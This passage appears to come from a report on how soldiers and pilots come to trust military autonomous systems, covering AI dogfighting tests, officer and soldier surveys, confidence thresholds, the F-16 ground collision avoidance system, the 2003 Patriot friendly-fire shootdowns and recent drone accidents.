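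An outsider would need the AI's record of wins and losses to judge how far pilots should trust it in combat. Officials refused to release that record on national security grounds and would say only that the AI "performed well in general" (Breaking Defense, 2024). They had good reason to keep enemies from learning how often the aircraft loses. As a result, the public evidence covers safety but not the combat reliability that pilots' trust is supposed to match. The Air Force has the figures and could compare them with pilots' trust in private.

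*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) gives more detailed results on runtime assurance from the same aircraft. During a week of flights, a filter based on control barrier functions blended a human pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter completed all 14 of its tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits.

### Measuring a pilot's trust in flight

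DARPA's programme separately measured pilots' trust in the AI. The pilot was meant to manage the wider battle from the cockpit while the AI did the dogfighting, so a pilot who kept looking up to check on the AI probably didn't trust it. Air Force test pilots flew many times in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. DARPA also held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year.

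Neither DARPA's announcement nor Kohler's gives figures for how much the pilots trusted the AI. In a related journal article, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell tracked pilots' eyes, heads and workload during live combat manoeuvres, while the pilots also did other tasks connected with the fight. The pilots did those tasks better, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more when a system helped them direct their attention.

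As with Spot, the autonomy was simulated, and the AI only appeared to control the aircraft. The rise in trust was an improvement only if the pilots had been checking the AI more than necessary. Their better performance on the other tasks is encouraging, but pilots can also do better on those tasks by failing to monitor an autopilot when they should.

Sensors appeal to researchers because they work continuously and don't interrupt anyone, whereas a pilot can't fill in a form during a high-g turn. But the signals are hard to interpret. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, compared about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from soldiers in an armoured-vehicle simulator with the soldiers' trust ratings. Heart rate, breathing and several measures of brain activity and eye movement were among those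 that correlated with trust in the machines.

About 15 of 300 unrelated variables would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Heart rate and breathing also correlated with the soldiers' trust in each other, and both change with effort and fear, so a fast heart rate does not necessarily indicate distrust of the robot. Crowell and colleagues present the work as exploratory and propose further studies in which they would change the level of trust on purpose. It would be premature to build a system that adjusts a robot's behaviour to a soldier's heart rate before such studies are done.

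The Iowa laboratory has since tested larger formations. In tests announced in November 2024, according to the Operator Performance Laboratory (2024), a human "battle manager" in one jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then worked together to defeat two mock enemy aircraft with simulated weapons. This changes what the person has to judge, because the battle manager has to track two aircraft instead of one and, unlike a pilot on board, can't feel either of them turn.

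### Breaching obstacles at Fort Bragg

By 2026 the Army was testing groups of machines together. In Project Sandhills 2.0, held at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August, soldiers drew routes on a digital map and sent autonomous trucks to clear a path through obstacles. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026), an Army account, describes rocket-assisted explosive line charges, drone swarms, and a truck-mounted turret that shot down drones within seconds. The turret tracked targets by sound and sight but needed a human's permission to fire.

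Breaching is among the most dangerous jobs in an army, so even an unreliable uncrewed truck might be better than a person. Colonel Jeff Burges, whose engineer brigade ran the project, told reporters that the days of a soldier running forward with a grapnel hook were over, according to Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026).

The Army calls these systems "attritable", which means cheap enough to lose, and this changes which failures matter for trust. A commander who sends enough trucks can accept one in four breaking down on the way. But it is unacceptable for one lane in four to look clear and still have mines in it, because soldiers will drive down it.

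Allums writes that the trucks cleared the obstacles but doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, and he reports no measures of trust. Explosive breaches are slow and expensive to repeat, so there were probably few attempts. Ten successes in a row would rule out only a failure rate of about 26% or more. Developers worked beside the soldiers throughout, which helps improve a prototype quickly but shows little about how soldiers will treat it when a screen freezes and no developer is there.

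The Army is going ahead before better data are available. On 1 October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Oliverio reports that it will prioritise autonomous capabilities, including breaching and reconnaissance, for fielding by fiscal year 2028. The Army chose four companies in July for a programme that includes an assessment planned for early 2027.

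That assessment would be a good opportunity to collect data the earlier trials lacked, most of it at little cost. Before each breach, the soldiers who have to use the lane could write down how likely they think it is to be clear. Engineers could then sweep the lane with a separate detector and record the result beside the prediction, along with the weather and the software version. If the Army assigned prototypes to platoons at random, it could also compare the platoons fairly. After 50 breaches, the Army would still know little about rare failures, but if soldiers had expected nine lanes in ten to be clear, it could tell whether the actual number was closer to nine or to six.

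## Surveys of what service members say they would trust

Few soldiers have worked with an autonomous robot for long, so researchers also ask service members what kind of system they would trust. Direct questions often produce obvious answers. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) surveyed more than 800 trainee officers in Australia. Over 86% of respondents rated accurate targeting as important, 83% rated safety as important, and fewer than 2% thought either was unimportant. A developer can't tell from these ratings how much accuracy the trainees would give up for, say, a robot that a person can stop.

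### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge whole systems instead of single features. Researchers list the features that might matter, and a computer randomly picks a level for each one. Respondents read each resulting description and rate how much they would trust the system. For example, one scouting robot might have high precision, full autonomy and no outside oversight, while the next might have moderate precision, a human supervisor and international oversight.

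Because the computer sets each feature separately, the highly precise robots are about as likely as the moderately precise ones to be fully autonomous or to lack oversight. Over many ratings, the other differences cancel out. If the highly precise robots average 3.8 out of 5 and the moderately precise ones 3.4, the 0.4 difference is due to precision. Respondents never have to say how much precision matters to them, so they are less likely to give an answer just because it sounds right.

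### What moved US officers' trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this method with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine descriptions that varied in nine features, producing more than 800 ratings.

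Lushenko converted the five-point trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of this table converts his main results back.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Effect in points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Oversight | International instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
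| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a human | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or fully manual operation. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it.

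Of the nine features, precision is the closest to reliability. Average trust was 0.59 for moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision, so most of the gain came between substantial and maximum. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. But no description included a track record, such as how many targets the system had identified correctly in its last 50 missions.

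The size of each effect depends on the range of levels that Lushenko chose, so the results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision. The casualty levels ran from almost no deaths to a massacre (one officer mentioned systems that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians), while even the least precise system had "moderate" precision. Officers also want precision partly because it prevents civilian deaths, and the descriptions already told them how many civilians would die. Precision might have mattered more without that information.

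The oversight result is more worrying for calibration because international oversight raised trust almost as much as moving from moderate to maximum precision, yet it doesn't by itself make a robot better at finding mines. The extra trust is reasonable if the overseers test the robot and can keep a bad one out of service, but it could become over-trust if they only check paperwork.

Lushenko presents the study as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but his scenario describes an army using a new technology in a war. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he applies the same survey to battlefield teams, which seems closer to that scenario. He also acknowledges there that the officers were a convenience sample and don't represent the US military, or even their own services.

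Younger people may answer differently. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes across the United States. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. A cadet might accept an inaccurate system because she knows how often it fails and thinks the mission justifies the risk, or because she hasn't thought about the failures, so accepting one isn't necessarily a sign of over-trust.

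### What soldiers want from robots and AI weapons

The Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, which ran the trust research with 114 soldiers, also collected opinions from soldiers at exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes four questionnaires. In the largest, 140 soldiers rated their agreement with ten statements about battlefield robots. Another, on lethal autonomous weapons, received 88 responses, which soldiers gave in their own words.

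The paper summarises all the questionnaires together and doesn't give scores for the ten statements. Soldiers expected the machines to make units more lethal, improve their chances of survival and reduce their workload, but didn't see them as teammates or substitutes for people. They were more comfortable with AI that finds and identifies targets than with AI that attacks them. Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let one identify and attack targets by itself.

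Many of their doubts concerned ordinary problems such as bad weather, flat batteries, lost connections and breakdowns. According to Mezzacappa's conference slides, soldiers most often advised developers to make weapons that are simple and reliable and don't slow the unit down. One soldier wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me".

Soldiers also expected to stay close to an AI weapon and watch it carefully to make sure it was working. If a squad has to monitor a robot this closely, the robot saves less work than its developers may have promised.

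### How confident an AI must be

In a smaller questionnaire, 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. They answered for three targets (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different phases of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The next table compares their answers with the accuracy that soldiers asked for in their own words.

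| What soldiers required | Level |
|---|---|
| AI's reported confidence, minimum | 60% |
| AI's reported confidence, average | 70–80% |
| Accuracy in telling friend from foe | At least 90% |
| Accuracy in recognising friendly troops and civilians | 100%, in some answers |

Mezzacappa and colleagues don't break down the confidence figures by target or phase, so we can't tell whether soldiers wanted more certainty before firing than before taking a closer look, or more for a person than for a robot. The averages are also rough because they come from only 22 people. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 15 points, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way.

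A confidence threshold implies a judgement about harm. Let G be the benefit of acting on a correct report and L the harm of acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the chance that the report is correct, acting is worthwhile when

p > L / (G + L)

A threshold of 75% therefore makes sense if a wrong action does three times as much harm as a right one does good. At 60%, the ratio is only 1.5. These ratios seem reasonable for sending a drone to take a closer look, but very low for shooting at someone who might be a civilian. A soldier who insists on never hitting a friend would need a threshold of 100%, and since no sensor is perfect, she could never rely on the AI's identification to fire.

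The 75% and 90% answers conflict less than they seem to, because a soldier who acts on every report above 75% confidence will also act on many at 85% or 95%. If the AI's confidence is accurate and the reports she accepts are spread evenly between 75% and 100%, about 88% of them will be correct.

### A threshold the AI should have failed

Suppose a soldier will act only if an AI reports at least 85% confidence that a person is an enemy fighter. The AI reports 90%, so she acts. But when engineers check its past reports, they find that only 75% of those marked "90%" were correct, which is below her threshold.

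In 100 such reports, she would expect 10 mistakes and be willing to accept 15, but she would get 25. Her 85% threshold implies that a wrong action does about 5.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. If each right action counts as +1, she expects a total of 90 − (10 × 5.7) = +33. The true total is 75 − (25 × 5.7), or about −67, so she would do better to ignore the AI.

The confidence an AI displays can also be too low. If it shows 80% but is right 95% of the time, the same soldier will reject reports that she should accept. Changing her threshold isn't a general solution, because the right adjustment differs from one AI to another. Engineers have to correct the display instead, so that the first AI shows "75%" and the second "95%".

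Developers can still use the questionnaire to learn roughly what level of certainty soldiers want, and commanders can challenge a threshold that seems too low for a lethal decision. But the soldiers were stating what they would require if the confidence figures were accurate, and nobody had shown them whether a particular AI's figures were accurate.

### Officers in Australia and Finland

In the 2019 Australian survey, Galliott and Wyatt described four robots with increasing autonomy and asked trainees whether they would deploy beside them in combat. Only 3% were reluctant when a human controlled every function, and 6% were reluctant when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions alone. But when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in a set area, 52% were willing or somewhat willing.

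In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, 48% of respondents in the army, 50% in the air force and 42% in the navy were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous lethal robot, which works out at about 47% overall. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that a "significant majority" would refuse. We get a majority only by including those who were unsure.

The descriptions included the robots' level of autonomy but not their success rates, so each trainee had to imagine how well the robots worked. Two trainees could reasonably give opposite answers if one pictured a clumsy prototype and the other a nearly perfect machine. In a later article on the design of such weapons, Galliott and Wyatt found that reliable and transparent decision-making mattered more to future officers than ease of use. They asked about features including a way to see how confident the robot was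 in its decisions.

A more recent survey, Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, covered 134 officers on the Finnish general staff course in 2023 and 2025. Many said they could rely on an AI's picture of the battlefield if the AI had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Others thought the technology wasn't ready yet.

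By autumn 2025, most of the Finnish officers' comments favoured using AI as widely as possible, partly because limits would give the enemy an advantage. Wanting a weapon because the enemy has one is different from trusting it, so this need not conflict with Lushenko's finding that Chinese or Russian adoption of a technology made no difference to trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls it a serious problem that officers can approve AI they don't trust.

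### Trust in a claimed record

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) surveyed 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and also gave them a task, which was to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After each decision, most cadets received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

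Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The description of the testing had almost no effect on a comparison group of 702 young civilians from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians'.

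The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. If a manufacturer exaggerated its testing, people who respond to such claims would be misled more than people who ignore them.

The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The advice was right only about half the time, so a cadet who could do the task well was usually better off ignoring it. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect skill at recognising aircraft, not a better understanding of AI.

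General questions about trust would not have revealed most of this. The cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the civilians changed their answers nearly twice as often.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the objects they saw. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people were confident in what they could see. Confidence thresholds probably matter more when a soldier can't see the target well enough to judge, which is also when she is least likely to notice that the AI is wrong.

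### What is missing

The US Air Force's public discussion of trust in 2026 has focused on preparing people to use AI. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. At an air force conference that September, an executive from Epirus, a counter-drone company with an obvious interest in users' trust, argued that operators with only seconds to respond must already trust their systems (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*).

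Doctrine and training could help airmen use a good system properly, but they could also make airmen comfortable with a bad one unless the training covers how often the system fails.

The soldiers in Mezzacappa and colleagues' survey wanted to know a weapon's past success and failure rates on similar missions, how accurately it distinguishes friend from foe, and the ranges at which it is safe and effective. Those who would make the decisions wanted to try the weapon themselves in many difficult conditions or, if they couldn't, to hear from soldiers who had. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the outcome.

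## What deployed systems and accidents show

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced in September 2014, is the best-documented success among military machines that can overrule a person. It is designed to stop a working aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot has passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Crashes of working aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

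Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot fills the role of the unverified main controller, and the software provides the monitor and the fallback. Hobbs and Li point out that it contains no machine learning.

### When Auto GCAS takes control

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes how the system combines satellite navigation with a digital map of the terrain. The system waits until the last instant to act. According to an Air Force Reserve Command article, if the aircraft's predicted path touches the terrain, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It then returns control to the pilot.

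Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 m/s over flat ground, at an angle of 30 degrees, so that it loses 100 m of height every second. The recovery needs:

- 100 m to roll upright, if that takes one second;
- 134 m to pull up. (Gravity cancels part of the 5 g, which leaves about 40 m/s² to bend the path upward. The path is then a curve with a radius of 200² / 40 = 1,000 m, and levelling out takes 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 m.)

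The software therefore has to take over at least 234 m above the ground, which is 2.3 seconds before impact. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it needs about 670 m, or 3.9 seconds.

A system that took over whenever the aircraft was below 670 m would be safe in both dives, but it would also take control on every low-level flight. Earlier developers had used height above the ground to judge whether an activation was a nuisance. The designers of Auto GCAS used time instead, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

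From these flights the designers worked out how late a takeover must be for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. They called the time between that point and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget". If pilots in the 30-degree dive would object to any takeover more than 3.5 seconds before impact, the budget is 1.2 seconds, and the software has to act within that time.

Warning systems had failed to solve the problem because they gave false alarms and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. The designers of Auto GCAS aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. They ranked "do no harm" to the pilot or aircraft above both staying out of the pilot's way and preventing collisions.

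### How many pilots it has saved

In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that the F-16's ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. An undated page from the laboratory gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Hobbs and Li gave the higher figures in 2023, so either the system has saved no F-16s since then or nobody has updated the count.

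The total also leaves out other aircraft. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes how the system saved an F-22 in June 2020. When the article was published, all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of F-16s had the system.

A save is unusually good evidence for an operational record, because the recorded flight path can show that the aircraft was heading for the ground and that the pilot wasn't reacting. But a list of saves omits crashes the system should have prevented and occasions when it took over unnecessarily. Even success in all 12 F-16 emergencies would rule out only a failure rate of about 22% or more. The 98% figure rests on engineering analysis of past crashes and on flight tests.

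Other forces are convinced enough by the system's record to buy it. Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet.

### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it protects only pilots who trust it enough to leave it on. The Air Force therefore had researchers study trust in the system before most pilots had used it. Nhut Ho, an engineer at California State University, Northridge, led the first study from 2012 to 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

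As part of that work, Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. They also trusted the system because they had seen it work in tests and because it recovers the aircraft the way pilots learn to. They liked a cue on the head-up display, two arrowheads that move toward each other as a takeover approaches, because it kept the takeover from surprising them.

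Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers who built the system and credited its success partly to how closely the engineers' culture matched that of the test pilots. They concluded that the design and testing encouraged calibrated trust. That is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from people judging their own work.

The researchers then followed pilots in ordinary squadrons. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews from the first year about how pilots' opinions of the system had formed and changed, including through stories and the system's reputation. Most pilots trusted Auto-GCAS for its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, but they kept some healthy scepticism. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware.

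The whole F-16 fleet has had about 12 saves in 12 years, so almost every pilot will finish her career without one. Stories matter so much because she has to rely on other people's reports to judge whether the system works in emergencies. She can learn from her own flights whether it interferes when it shouldn't, and if she has flown 500 hours without a needless takeover, she has good grounds for leaving it on.

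The Air Force passes some of these reports on in person. After the system pulled up his F-16, a pilot with the call sign Ocho and his instructor visited Edwards Air Force Base, where a test squadron had proved the system. They met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a pilot from that squadron who died with a photographer in 2001 when a jet without the system hit the ground. A squadron that hears such stories will probably leave the system on, which is the right choice. But only pilots who survive can tell their stories, so stories alone would tend to make any rescue system sound better than it is.

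*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, reports a strong positive link between how useful pilots considered the system and how much they used it. This result comes from a single survey, which didn't test whether the pilots were right about the system's usefulness.

Pilots may trust the system too much or too little. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who believes the system will always save her might fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground she can go. Ho and colleagues also found that the cue could change how pilots fly. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who thought a single mistake by the system would probably make pilots switch it off. If the system prevents 98% of ground collisions, it will fail in about one emergency in 50. A squadron that switched it off after that failure would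 lose its protection in the other 49.

Auto GCAS is an easy case for calibrated trust. Leaving it on is nearly always right, so the pilot only has to decide once, whereas the squad leader has to judge each "route clear" report separately. The task is also narrow, because hills stay where the map shows them and the software doesn't have to handle deliberate deception.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is the opposite case. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. Razin and Alexander (2024) trace the history in *Developing AI Trust*, drawing on the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army.

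Patriot had a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode that people were meant to supervise. The Army knew the automatic mode had problems with aircraft but considered it suitable for defence against missiles, which leave little time to decide. Patriot's reported successes in the 1991 Gulf War gave it a strong reputation, but it also had repeated close calls with friendly aircraft. An unpublished report predicted further trouble, while the Army and its main contractor continued to praise the system.

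Before the 2003 war, the Army's testing of Patriot against aircraft consisted of a few live intercepts, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war, many with features that the tests hadn't included. If Patriot had handled 300 simulated flights without a mistake, the rule used earlier for the scouting robot would rule out only error rates of about 1% or more. A rate just below 1% would still mean almost 300 misidentified aircraft in 30,000 sorties.

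Even a far more accurate Patriot system would have been dangerous. If it had classified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly, it would still have mistaken three of 30,000 for missiles. It engaged nine real ballistic missiles in the whole war, so a quarter of the targets shown to crews as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. Patriot actually engaged nine missiles successfully and shot down two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of those 11 targets was friendly.

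The crews didn't know this. They knew that Patriot kept hitting missiles, and they had learned in training to trust it. When the system misidentified the Tornado as a missile heading towards the battery, the aircraft's transponder gave no friendly reply and the crew fired. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising general threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. Patriot shot down the F/A-18C in a similar way about ten days later.

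Razin and Alexander argue that in both cases the operators had the ability and time to examine the track, see that it wasn't a missile, and stop the launch or destroy the interceptor in flight. A minute is enough for a crew that has practised this and expects some tracks to be false, but it is very little for a crew that believes a missile is coming at it and has never been taught what a false track looks like. An analysis of the shootings cited by Wilson and colleagues concluded that complex technology makes expert operators more necessary. The Army had in effect treated automation as reducing the need for expertise.

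### Which of the three tools would have helped

A better explanation might have saved the Tornado. If the screen had shown why the system classified the track as a missile, along with the height, speed and path that didn't fit, a trained operator could have questioned the classification. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people rejected wrong advice more often when they could compare the machine's reasons with what they already knew. The battery's crew knew little that they could have used for comparison, because the battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived and they couldn't see the wider airspace. They had also learned to trust the machine, so a list of reasons might have made the wrong answer more convincing.

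A runtime monitor could have enforced a measurable limit, for example by blocking automatic fire at anything in the corridor that friendly aircraft used to fly home. It would have had much more difficulty checking the classification itself, just as a monitor would have difficulty checking whether a person is a combatant. There was also no safe fallback, because holding fire whenever the monitor was unsure could have led to deaths too. In 1991, 28 American soldiers died in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, when Patriot failed to engage an Iraqi missile.

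An assurance case would probably have helped most, because it would have required someone to write down the claim that Patriot could tell missiles from friendly aircraft in a crowded sky. The evidence for that claim was clearly thin, and the 1991 close calls were evidence against it. The Army could have responded by restricting the automatic mode, adding tests with realistic air traffic or teaching crews to look for false tracks. But the Army already knew about some of these faults and fielded the system anyway. Writing them down again would have changed little unless someone with the power to delay or restrict Patriot was accountable for them.

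### Landing by hand

Under-trust is harder to find in accident records because it rarely looks like a failure of trust. Wilson and colleagues describe the US Army's Shadow drone, which has a highly reliable automatic landing system. Some operators refuse to use it and land manually, following a long checklist that gives them more chances to make mistakes. If an operator skips a step and the drone crashes, the record may list human error, although the operator had first chosen not to use the automation.

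Wilson and colleagues mention manual landing only as an example of disuse. They don't give success rates for manual or automatic landings, so we can't apply Okamura and Yamada's test. Some manual landings would be sensible even if the automatic system is better, since an operator who never lands by hand won't be ready to take over when it fails.

Experience may not correct the habit of landing by hand. Suppose the automatic system crashes once in 1,000 landings and an operator crashes once in 200. Over 100 landings with each method, there is a 90% chance of no crash with the automatic system and a 61% chance of none by hand. Many operators would therefore see no difference and keep using the method they prefer, and the Army would lose about four more drones for every 1,000 landings made by hand. Landings are easy to count, though, so the Army could find out which method is safer by recording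 how each landing was made and how it ended.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly beside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after takeoff in California. Nobody was hurt. A joint review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* also attributes the loss to the autopilot.

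This failure resembles the faulty distance sensor in the earlier worked example. A monitor that used the same wrong weight would have miscalculated which states the aircraft could recover from, and might have approved the commands that crashed it. To catch the error, the monitor would have needed its own estimate of the weight, for instance from how quickly the aircraft accelerated along the runway. Even then, an aircraft that has just left the ground has very little room to carry out a fallback.

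The programme recovered quickly. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that by 1 December the same type of aircraft had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The successful shot is a good sign for the weapon, but it is little evidence of whether the autopilot has other faults of the kind that caused the crash. Pilots who will fly beside these jets need to know how many flights the corrected software has made, and with what loads.

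Reuters reported in August 2025 that two drone boats had collided in a US Navy test off California after one stalled. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

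The towing crew assumed that an idle boat would stay idle, an assumption so ordinary that trust questionnaires are unlikely to cover it. A clear signal that the boat could still accept commands, or a physical switch to cut its engine during a tow, might have helped them more than an account of its reasoning. Because the accident had a mixture of causes, it is hard for outsiders to know which remedy would have been enough.

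These were all tests, and they are better evidence about the machines' reliability than about people's trust in them, because nobody had to choose between relying on a machine and doing a dangerous job by hand.

People also make lethal mistakes without autonomous systems. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near Iran. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter is believed to have shot it down. A drone boat reportedly helped to rescue the pilot. The cause was still provisional a day later, but the case illustrates why the two Patriot shootings should be compared with how often people shoot down friendly aircraft in similar conditions. Making fewer such mistakes than people would not be enough to justify using an automatic system, but a commander who switches it off has to rely on something else.

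Decision aids for targeting only recommend targets and leave the attack to people, but they raise a related problem. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Patriot crews also had the power to say no, but that power is of little use to someone who lacks time, independent information and practice in using it.

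### What accident records leave out

Accident records leave out the occasions when a person handled a machine correctly. Other Patriot crews may have looked at a false track in 2003 and stopped the launch. The two shootings are consistent with ten crews having faced such a track and eight having stopped the launch, in which case better training for the other two might be enough. They are also consistent with only two crews having faced one and both having fired, which would mean the problem was much deeper.

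Secrecy widens the gap. Armed forces have the same reason to hide how often a missile system misidentifies aircraft as they had to withhold the dogfighting AI's results, and manufacturers prefer to publish successes rather than failures. The public record is therefore likely to contain the successes they chose to advertise and any disasters too visible to hide.

Causes also look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. Razin and Alexander note that each Patriot shooting had many contributing factors, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. Investigators can choose which factor to emphasise, and a psychologist, a radar engineer and a general may choose differently. If the track in one of these shootings had been a real missile and the crew had stopped Patriot from firing, an inquiry might well have criticised them for not trusting the system.

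Over-trust is partly an inference of this kind. Nobody asked the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, in the minute before they fired, how likely they thought it was that the system had made a mistake. They may have been certain it was right, or they may have had serious doubts and fired anyway because they believed they would die if they waited and the threat was real.
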